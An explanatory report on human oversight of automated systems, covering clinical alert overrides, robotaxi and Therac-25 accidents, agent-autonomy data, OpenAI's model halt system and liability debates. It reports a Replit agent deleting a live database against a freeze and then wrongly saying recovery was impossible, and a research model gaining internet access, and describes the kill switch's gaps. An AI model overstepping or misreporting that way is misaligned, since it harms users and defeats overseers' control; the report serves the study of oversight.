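*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the early studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. The range is wide partly because hospitals set their systems to warn about different things. The override rate alone is not enough to tell whether clinicians were careless or the alerts were useless.

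*Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) covers about 157,000 alerts from three years of outpatient care, of which doctors overrode 52.6%. Nanji and colleagues compared a sample of the overrides with the patients' charts and judged about half of those overrides appropriate.

Doctors in that study overrode 77% of allergy warnings and 78% of recommendations about patients with poor kidney function. The reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. A hospital that monitored only override rates would have missed that doctors were mostly ignoring good advice about kidney patients.

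### Insulin pumps and incident reports

Automated insulin pumps record when the automation is on, and many users upload the data. Breton and Kovatchev (2021), in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, analysed uploads from more than 9,000 users of Tandem's system and found that the median user had the automation running 94% of the time over a year. The sample excludes people who stopped using the system or sharing their data. The other 6% includes both interventions, when a user deliberately switched the automation off, and interruptions caused by sensor dropouts.

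Harm is recorded separately. In the United States, manufacturers must report to the FDA when they learn that a medical device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. The FDA publishes the reports in a database but warns against calculating rates from them, because many incidents go unreported, some reports are duplicates, and nobody records how many people used the device without trouble.

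The reports are more useful for finding unexpected kinds of failure. In 2024, a faulty version of Tandem's phone app kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery and could make the pump shut down and stop delivering insulin sooner than its user expected. The FDA counted 224 reported injuries by mid-April of that year. The dosing algorithm was not at fault, so a record of how often users override doses would not have revealed the problem.

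### Whether the overseer keeps the skill

A person can correct a machine only while they can still do the task. Colonoscopy is one of the few tasks where this ability is measured, because doctors have an established quality score, the adenoma detection rate. It is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues that compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced detection software. The doctors kept access to the software but still did many examinations without it, so the study measures the effect of having used AI at other times.

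In unaided examinations, the 19 experienced doctors' adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The association remained after adjusting for other factors.

The before-and-after comparison was not randomised and covered only three months on either side. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or a seasonal change in workload may have made the doctors hurry. A fall this large within three months would be alarming if the software caused it, but the study should be repeated in other countries before a hospital plans around the result. The result also matters for any hospital that relies on its nurses to take over triage when an AI tool goes down.

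### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed public record of people overseeing a general-purpose agent. It covers late 2025 and early 2026 and draws on two sources. The first is Claude Code, an agent for programmers, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions because the product is its own. The second is a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message) that customers' software made through Anthropic's public interface.

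Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch to full automatic approval.

| Measure in Claude Code | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions on full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% |

A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn to more than 45 minutes by January 2026.

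Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check every step beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and the rising interruption rate makes it unlikely that experienced users have stopped watching altogether. But Anthropic notes that they may also take on harder tasks, which need more input from them. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to continue.

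The reasons for interruptions suggest that most are ordinary collaboration. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also commonly interrupted to do the next step themselves. No listed reason was that the agent was about to cause harm, though some corrections may have prevented harm. On complex tasks, the agent stops to ask questions more often than users interrupt it.

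Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, and should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The company sells the agent, so it benefits from fewer approval prompts. The experimental evidence is mixed. Yan's participants blocked the most overreaching actions when they had to approve each action, but still let four in ten through. Willison, who writes a blog about AI tools, also thinks automatic approval is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it still misses some cases.

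*The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that users approved 93% of agents' permission requests. Like the hospital override rates, this figure doesn't show whether the decisions were right. Users supervised perfectly if 93% of the requests were harmless and they refused the rest, but they could have produced the same rate by approving nearly everything without reading it. In Yan's experiment, 11 of the 18 actions were necessary, so the right approval rate was 61%, but nobody has published the right rate for real work.

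Anthropic has much less information about its customers' agents. About 73% of the tool calls in the sample appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one kind of safeguard. Both figures are probably too high, because Anthropic used a model to classify the calls, and manual checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. At least 27% of the calls, about 270,000 in the sample, therefore had no sign of human involvement. People were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex.

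Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That proportion is reassuring, but it still amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample. Nearly half of all the calls were for software engineering, where people can test a result and undo it, so the proportion of irreversible actions could be higher in sales or finance.

### Stopping a model at the developer

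A user's stop button halts one agent, but the developer can also cut off the model itself. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system for doing this, which halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how research jobs are halted. Control Room gives each job an identity number when it starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the computers running the model check whether that number is still authorised. If a researcher or a monitoring system has ordered a halt, they refuse the request. A halt can take up to 35 seconds because these computers briefly store recent answers instead of checking with Control Room on every request. If Control Room breaks down, they refuse all requests.

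This stop is well designed, mainly because it does not rely on the job's own code, but it does less than the phrase "kill switch" suggests. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the surrounding program may keep running after its authorisation ends, though it gets no more output from the model. A script that the model had already written and started could, in principle, also keep running.

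The new 35-second maximum for a halt also starts only when someone decides to stop. In a September case that CIOL describes, a reviewer acknowledged an alert within about three minutes, but the training run continued for roughly two and a half hours after the alert because of confusion over whether the monitoring system should have stopped it automatically. OpenAI has not published how often it uses Control Room or how many halts turn out to be false alarms.

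Control Room does not cover ChatGPT or the products that customers build on OpenAI's models. OpenAI has other tools for withdrawing a model from these, but they act on a whole deployment. If a hospital's triage aid and a shop's chatbot use the same model, withdrawing it stops both.

Stopping one misbehaving agent inside a customer's product is harder. Control Room works because every research job carries an identity number, and outside traffic may have no equivalent. Anthropic reported in February that it had no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's software into one session. A developer in that position could block the customer's entire account, but could not easily identify the one agent that is deleting files. Even then, the agent might continue if the customer's software is set to switch to another company's model when the first stops responding.

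### Who keeps the records

UN Regulation 157 requires cars with automated lane-keeping to store the time of each takeover request, handover and emergency stop. German law goes further for driverless vehicles, whose keepers must store the number and times of the manoeuvres that a technical supervisor approves, and the delay in the connection. The federal motor transport authority may request this data, so it can obtain much of what the seven American companies declined to give a senator. In the United States, NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles and publishes the reports, but no comparable requirement covers requests for help.

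| | Vehicles | Medical devices | General-purpose agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must keep records | Car makers and operators, with details that differ by country | Manufacturers, for incidents; hospitals hold the override logs | Providers and deployers, once the EU's high-risk rules apply; otherwise mostly by choice |
| What is public | US crash reports and some staffing figures | FDA incident reports and occasional studies | Usage reports that developers choose to publish |
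| What regulators usually lack | Requests per mile, waiting times and wrong advice | Hours of use behind the incidents, and whether overrides were right | Approvals and stops inside customers' products |

Better access to operating records would help only up to a point, because the number of interventions depends both on how many errors a system makes and on how many of them the overseer notices. Suppose one system makes ten errors in 1,000 results and its overseer corrects all ten, while another makes 50 errors in 1,000 results and its overseer notices and corrects only ten. Both records would show ten interventions, but 40 of the second system's errors would go uncorrected.

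Someone has to examine results that nobody corrected to find errors that went unnoticed. The reviews that Tesla and May Mobility described to Senator Markey draw on cases in which remote staff had already dealt with a car, so they can find bad advice but not the occasions when a car should have asked for help and didn't. A random sample would cover both and need not be large. If 1% of a system's uncorrected results are wrong, checking 300 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

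## Investigations of accidents and incidents

Operating records show how many interventions occurred but seldom why one failed or never happened. Accident investigators can often determine this, though the evidence is much better for vehicles and medical devices than for general-purpose AI, where most of what is known comes from users and developers.

### The test driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*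 (2019).

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and ignored her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, to allow for false alarms and give the operator time to act. After that second, full braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

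Vasquez was streaming a television programme on her phone and had looked down for nearly a third of the trip. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. An operator who trusted the software to find the danger first would have had 1.2 seconds, less than half the average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found in experiments.

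The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Five months before the collision, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during tests because the Volvo radar might interfere with Uber's automated driving system. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking might have prevented the collision or made it less severe.

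Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber.

The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make companies submit safety assessments before testing and that Arizona vet applications for tests, but it cannot compel either to act. Uber itself made the clearest changes. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car, kept Volvo's automatic braking on, installed a camera that alerts operators who look away for several seconds, and limited each turn in the driver's seat to four hours.

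### Cruise's remote staff and its regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. Cruise (2024) filed two reports with a state regulator, one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the causes and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what the company told officials.

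Exponent concluded that a human driver probably could not have avoided hitting the woman either. The car stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact, but its software had wrongly registered a side collision, which it was programmed to respond to by pulling over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from accepting this position. The car moved off with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped for good 8.8 seconds after the impact, when the system detected a fault because one wheel was turning so differently from the others. Exponent found that an attentive driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

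Cruise's remote staff in Arizona were connected to the car. According to notes from an internal review, one of them saw the woman land on the bonnet and heard the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Their first input came after the final stop. They had seven seconds between the two stops to understand a confusing scene and act, which is very little time for someone not already watching that car. Software that kept the car still whenever it might have hit a person would have protected her better than faster staff. The remote staff did help afterwards, because firefighters and police at the scene could tell them to keep the car where it was.

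Regulators also lacked information. By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. When Cruise staff met officials that day, they planned to play a full video and wait for questions. They did not mention the dragging in their meetings with NHTSA or the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and a poor internet connection interrupted the video. The DMV says the footage it saw ended at the first stop. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

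Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees had intentionally misled regulators. Its report also includes second-hand accounts that an employee was relieved the DMV had not asked about the dragging. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that GM was also the law firm's client, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's. Cruise later accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The company paid a $500,000 fine and, under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, had to set up a safety compliance programme and report annually to prosecutors.

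### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a company statement in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited at junctions with their hazard lights on.

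The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That figure may count some cars more than once, because Waymo's whole fleet, spread over five metropolitan areas, was then a little over 2,500. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

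The assistants had the authority and every reason to clear each car, but there were too few of them to handle so many requests at once. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency workers, and one response took almost an hour. Waymo finally stopped the service. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), Waymo said it told the fleet to pull over and park so that it could bring the cars back to its depots "in waves". It then updated the software so that cars would cross dark junctions "more decisively". The update addresses the queue by relying less on human confirmation. Its safety depends on how often the assistants had been preventing mistakes, which Waymo has not published.

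At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had for each car. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal regulator, called for federal rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

Robotaxis stalled again in the crowds on 4 July 2026, trapping shuttle buses, and tow trucks took three to four hours to remove some of the cars, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state to make companies show in tests that their cars can cope with large events. California's new deadlines for answering emergency workers would not be enough on their own, because a company can meet them on an ordinary day and still run out of staff in a blackout.

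### Therac-25 and the "proceed" key

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses, and several of them died. The fullest account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by the computer scientists Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner.

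In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, entered the wrong type of beam, corrected it quickly and started the treatment. A software fault, triggered only by fast editing, left the machine set up incorrectly. After the first burst, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", with a reading that suggested the patient had received too little radiation. The operator's manual did not explain the code. She pressed the "P" key, for "proceed", and the machine fired again. The patient had probably received around a hundred times the intended dose. He was trying to get off the table when the second burst hit him. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

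Operators of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine routinely pressed "P" to resume treatment after a fault. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 faults on some days, mostly apparent underdoses, and operators could resume after many of them with that single key. The operator in Tyler, Texas, said her instructors had told her about so many safety mechanisms that she believed an overdose was virtually impossible. After a patient there was overdosed, engineers from the manufacturer, AECL, inspected the machine, could not reproduce the fault and let the hospital resume treatment. Less than a month later, the same operator saw the same message, and another patient received a fatal overdose. She then worked with the hospital's physicist until they could trigger the fault on purpose.

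AECL, the manufacturer of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, had relied on software for protection that earlier models had also built into the hardware. The lawsuits over the accidents ended in settlements. Under pressure from the FDA, AECL added independent hardware protection and clearer messages. After any fault in measuring the dose, operators could no longer press "P" to proceed and had to re-enter the whole treatment. American hospitals had no duty to report such accidents to the FDA at the time, but a 1990 law required them to report deaths and serious injuries caused by devices.

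### Glucose sensors that read too low

In November 2025, Abbott announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors, which people with diabetes wear on the arm, were giving falsely low glucose readings. The company linked the fault to one production line and estimated that it affected about three million sensors in the United States. It had received 736 reports of severe harm worldwide, and reports of seven deaths, potentially associated with the fault.

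Someone who sees a low glucose reading may eat sugar or skip insulin. If the readings are falsely low for long enough, this can raise their glucose dangerously. The wearer could have intervened by checking with a fingerstick test, as the instructions advise when a reading doesn't match how they feel. But a single false low looks exactly like a real one, and a real low is an emergency in which it is sensible to eat sugar before testing. A pump that automatically adjusts insulin to such readings would reduce the dose without the wearer deciding anything.

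Abbott told users to stop using the affected sensors, which they could identify by serial number, and offered replacements. Reports to manufacturers and regulators made the pattern visible, since an individual wearer had little chance of telling whether a problem came from a faulty production line.

### An agent that deleted a database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin learned of the deletion only when he questioned the agent. It wrongly told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it.

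Lemkin could stop the agent at any time, but the deletion was finished before he knew about it. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent still had the technical permission to change the live data. The agent's wrong answer about recovery was arguably the more dangerous error, because a user who believed it might have stopped trying to recover the data.

No authority investigated the incident. The evidence is mainly the posts and screenshots that Lemkin published and the response of Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. Replit said it would automatically separate the development database from the live one, make restoring data easier and add a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss. Separating the databases is the most valuable of these changes because it works even when the agent disregards an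 instruction and nobody is watching.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company's strongest models continually test the containment. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

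The eleven-day pause was possible because a training run has a good safe state. Stopping it costs money and delays the work, but no patient or passenger depends on it. Deciding quickly to stop is harder. In the September case that CIOL described, confusion over automatic stopping let a run continue for about two and a half hours after an alert.

OpenAI detected the problem, investigated it, decided on the remedy and wrote the public account. It deserves credit for stopping and for publishing anything, but outsiders can't check the account against the logs.

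### The cases against the four conditions

Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight are causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The table covers only the first three because the available evidence gives no sign in any of the cases that the person at the controls wanted to cause harm.

| Case | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control |
|---|---|---|---|
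| Tempe | Yes: brake and steering wheel | Clear view of the road | Failed: eyes on a phone |
| Cruise | Seven seconds at most | Partial: saw the impact | No known lapse |
| Blackout | Yes for one car, too little for the fleet | One question at a time | No known lapse |
| Therac-25 | Yes: could refuse to proceed | Failed: unexplained code, false dose reading, no view of the patient | Worn down by routine faults |
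| Glucose sensors | Yes: a finger-prick test | Failed: false readings looked real | No known lapse |
| Replit agent | None once the command ran | Failed: learned of it afterwards | No known lapse |
| OpenAI | Yes: could halt training | An alert, but unclear rules | No known lapse |

Tempe is the only one of these cases in which an overseer with a clear view and working controls failed to look, and the only one in which a court convicted the overseer. In the others, a more alert overseer would have made less difference. The Therac-25 operator was alert enough the second time to help find the fault, but only after the overdose.

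Intentions matter more at the company level. Uber's supervisors seldom watched the footage they had of operators, and Cruise gave regulators an incomplete account. Whether the law should hold the person at the controls responsible for failures that an employer or manufacturer made likely is a question of who should have the duty.

Human intervention can also make things worse. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus, then passed it after a human assistant gave the car a wrong answer, according to Volný's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*, a Czech article that draws on the NTSB's investigation.

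### Who investigates

Vehicle accidents are the easiest to investigate publicly. Cruise's first crash report to NHTSA was due within a day of its accident. The NTSB does not assign blame, and courts may not use its reports in civil actions for damages, which makes it easier for companies and witnesses to be frank. State regulators can act on what they learn. According to *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026), an opinion piece by a climate campaigner, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after three of its cars drove into a construction closure.

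Reporting still has gaps. Hatlestad notes that Waymo gives the state data on how long its cars block traffic but redacts them from the public version. Volný reports that California police have been able since July 2026 to write a formal notice when a driverless car breaks traffic rules. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone could have been injured.

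For medical devices, manufacturers in the United States and the EU must report serious incidents, and regulators can inspect factories and seek recalls. EU law normally gives manufacturers 15 days to report, shortened to 10 for a death and 2 for a serious threat to public health. These systems are better at finding a faulty product than at explaining what a nurse or patient could see at the time. The United States has no equivalent of the NTSB for medical devices.

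General-purpose AI has only some of these arrangements. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice have committed to incident-reporting deadlines much like those for medical devices. California requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. These duties cover the gravest harms, so developers would not normally have to report an agent that wipes a customer's database under California's law. The EU's AI Office can demand information and inspect premises to enforce the AI Act, but it has no duty to publish a full account of each serious accident. Volunteers run public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which rely heavily on press reports. No public body routinely investigates incidents by collecting an agent's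 logs, interviewing its user and publishing its findings.

### What case evidence leaves out

Investigators examine cases in which something went wrong. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and its operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing outside a crosswalk. Presumably some operators braked in time. Nobody published a count of those interventions, so the crash can't show whether having one operator in a car usually worked well or depended on luck.

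A successful intervention often leaves no trace outside the company. When a radiologist rejects a wrong rating from the software, the final report looks like any other correct report, and a user who cancels an agent's bad command has no harm to post about. Collecting these near misses requires a separate system, like the one US aviation has run since the 1970s, in which pilots and controllers confidentially report their own mistakes.

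Average crash rates can correct the impression that a few accidents give, but they leave out some incidents. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) cites an insurance industry study in which Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, and points out that such figures don't include a car that blocks an ambulance.

Hindsight also distorts the cases. An investigator knows which second mattered and can work out that an attentive driver had time to brake, but the driver had to stay ready throughout a 19-minute trip in which nothing else had happened.

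## Arguments about where the duty should lie

Prosecutors charged the test driver in Tempe but not Uber, which had cut each test car's crew from two people to one. Scholars disagree about who should have to make oversight work: the person at the controls, the employer, the maker of the product or the developer of the model. Some doubt that lawmakers should rely on human overseers at all.

### The case against relying on overseers

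Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. Green's argument against them has three steps:

- People are unable to do the oversight that the policies ask of them.
- The policies still make the algorithms look safe, so agencies can adopt faulty or controversial ones without dealing with their underlying problems.
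- When something goes wrong, vendors and agencies can blame the lower-level employee who was supposed to catch it.

Experiments largely support Green's claim about people's abilities, though "unable" is too strong. Doctors who oversaw the skin-disease system CORA caught only a third of its errors, and people who approved an agent's actions one by one stopped about six in ten of the actions that overreached. Such oversight is a weak safeguard but better than none. Drivers are a clearer exception, since most take over within a few seconds of a warning.

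The claim that oversight rules help bad systems survive is harder to test. The Polish job centres where managers discouraged overrides fit Green's account, but one case can't show that the government would have dropped the algorithm if advisers had never had authority to override it.

Green would make institutions responsible instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. This would take time and money even for tools that turn out to be useful, and the agency would have to gather the evidence again whenever the vendor changed the software substantially.

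The proposal suits public bodies, which already answer to voters. A private company that buys an office agent has no equivalent public to consult, but a regulator could still require the company or its supplier to show that oversight works, without the public vote.

### Who absorbs the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Many people and machines share control of an automated system, but the public and the courts tend to focus on the person nearest to the accident. Elish argues that this person can be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

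The Tempe crash fits this argument only in part. The driver could have prevented it by watching the road, but she was also the only safeguard protecting a pedestrian from faulty software. In the other accidents that investigators have examined closely, the human operator usually went unpunished. Cruise paid a fine for its false report, and its remote staff faced no reported charges.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies the ways human-in-the-loop arrangements fail. It finds that the causes are often outside the person's control and urges lawmakers to avoid "scapegoating". Britain's immunity for the user-in-charge protects drivers from this. In its 2023 advice on remote driving, the Law Commission of England and Wales proposed that a licensed organisation should employ the drivers, which would give a regulator someone other than the individual driver to hold to account.

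Relieving the operator of responsibility does not guarantee that the manufacturer takes it on. Koopman's *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* argues that the automated vehicle industry has campaigned for state laws that make owners, fleet operators or even the computer responsible when a software fault causes a crash. A computer has no money to pay a fine. Yoshida's *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question* reports that statutes naming the automated driving system as the driver leave it unclear who was driving when a remote assistant's information changes what the car does. Texas has such a statute, so the question remains open for the Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus in Austin.

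### What the person is there to do

Green's objection assumes that the overseer's job is to catch errors. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that people may be involved for several other reasons, and that lawmakers seldom decide which ones they mean.

"Humans in the Loop", by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, calls the usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker adds a person to do something that an algorithm does badly, and expects the combination to have the strengths of both. But the combination creates new problems, such as over-trust and bad handovers, which need their own rules. The three scholars take no side on whether people or algorithms should make a given decision, partly because they generally disagree with each other about it.

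They distinguish nine roles. The table matches each with an example from vehicles, medicine or office work.

| Role | What the person contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes errors, bias or a poor fit to the situation | A radiologist rejects a wrong rating |
| Resilience | Keeps things going or makes them safe when the system fails | Nurses do triage while the software is down |
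| Justificatory | Gives reasons that make a decision more acceptable | An official explains why an applicant got no support |
| Dignitary | Spares someone from having only a machine decide about them | A recruiter talks to an applicant before rejecting them |
| Accountability | Answers for the outcome | A doctor signs a report |
| Stand-in | Shows that a person took part | A second name appears on a form |
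| Friction | Slows the process down | A user confirms a deletion |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a human job in existence | A law preserves a post that software could fill |
| Interface | Helps others deal with the system | A clinic assistant photographs a patient's retina |

Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026) describes a new Washington State law, HB 5395, that requires a physician to review certain algorithmic decisions. Even if the review caught few errors, a patient might reasonably want a doctor to make and explain the decision, which answers part of Green's case. Unions also support such laws because they protect jobs, although Just Tech worries that the laws could co-opt workers instead of serving them.

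Separating the roles also shows where they conflict. A person whose job is to slow a process down is badly placed to intervene quickly when it fails. Someone who is made accountable but cannot change the outcome is in the position Elish describes. If a law is presented as a safety measure but the person is there only to preserve a job, Green's point about false reassurance still applies.

Crootof and colleagues recommend that regulators specify the human's role, consider the setting and regulate the whole system of people and machines, including the design of the technology and the organisation around it. They cite the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as successes, and the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act as an example to avoid. The drawback is that regulators must understand each job in detail. They can do this for a train driver, but someone who uses an office agent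 may have a different role in every task.

### Whether the duty transfers to agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 of the AI Act assumes an overseer can follow what a system is doing in real time, and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. AI agents often meet neither condition, so a provider could include every feature that Article 14 lists and still leave people without effective control. They add that close oversight is expensive and removes much of the reason for using an agent, which is that it works by itself.

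The paper opens with an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office vending machine. It repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. An improved version at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. An overseer who saw one discount might have thought it reasonable. The problem was the series of decisions, whereas Article 14 gives the overseer a power to reject an individual output.

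Evidence from agents in use only partly supports the argument. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent interrupt it regularly, so people can evidently follow some agents well enough to step in. Very few of the actions in Anthropic's sample of customers' agents appeared irreversible. But Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database before he knew about it.

Like AI agents, medical devices can take irreversible actions, such as delivering a dose of insulin. But an insulin pump's maker knows which action is dangerous and can cap the dose, whereas the maker of a general-purpose agent may not know which of its many possible actions would be dangerous for a particular customer.

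Scholars who accept that many agents don't fit Article 14 draw opposite conclusions. Gardhouse and colleagues think policymakers need to change course. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act, so their providers should not sell them for high-risk uses once the rules apply. On the second view, Article 14 is working because it keeps these agents out of high-risk uses. That position is coherent, but a provider can respond by excluding high-risk uses from its marketing, and customers may then use the agent for them anyway.

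### Leaving the duty with whoever chooses the use

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, defends the current law's division of duties, arguing that responsibility should follow control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. A model's developer controls its design and training, so it should be responsible for safety measures and documentation. The hospital should be responsible for oversight because it controls who uses the product, for which patients, and whether anyone checks the result, while the developer cannot ensure that a nurse is present in a ward it doesn't know about.

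One approach is to leave the duty with the deployer. A hospital, for example, would keep its duties under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, and most of the cost would be staff time. Accident investigations partly support this approach, because several failures came from choices that only the operator could make, such as how many people Uber put in a car or how many assistants Waymo had on duty during the San Francisco blackout.

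The main objection is that the organisation closest to the patient often knows least about the model, because it relies on documents that each company in the chain writes for the next. Gardhouse and colleagues add that organisations may not even know that they have a duty. They cite an expert-led study of 106 uses of AI in which nearly 40% could not be conclusively assigned to a risk category. Teichmann proposes improving the information passed down the chain through standard descriptions of a model's limits, which would feed into each product's instructions, and clearer guidance on when someone who retrains a model becomes a provider.

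Better documents would help a hospital choose and configure a tool, but they can't help a radiologist spot which of today's ratings is wrong. The control principle also has the awkward consequence that a company can reduce its obligations by releasing a model's weights and so giving up the ability to stop it. Teichmann notes that the Act relaxes some duties after such a release because the developer no longer controls how the model is used.

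### Moving more of it to the model provider

Developers could be required to supply the parts of oversight that don't depend on the setting, without taking on the whole duty. These parts include a reliable way to interrupt a long task, an accurate record of each action and a way to tell a customer's agents apart. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the Code of Practice for offering little on such measures beyond a brief reference to making a model's reasoning visible. They also argue that product makers can't help users interpret outputs or detect failures without more detailed information about the model than the Act requires its developer to disclose.

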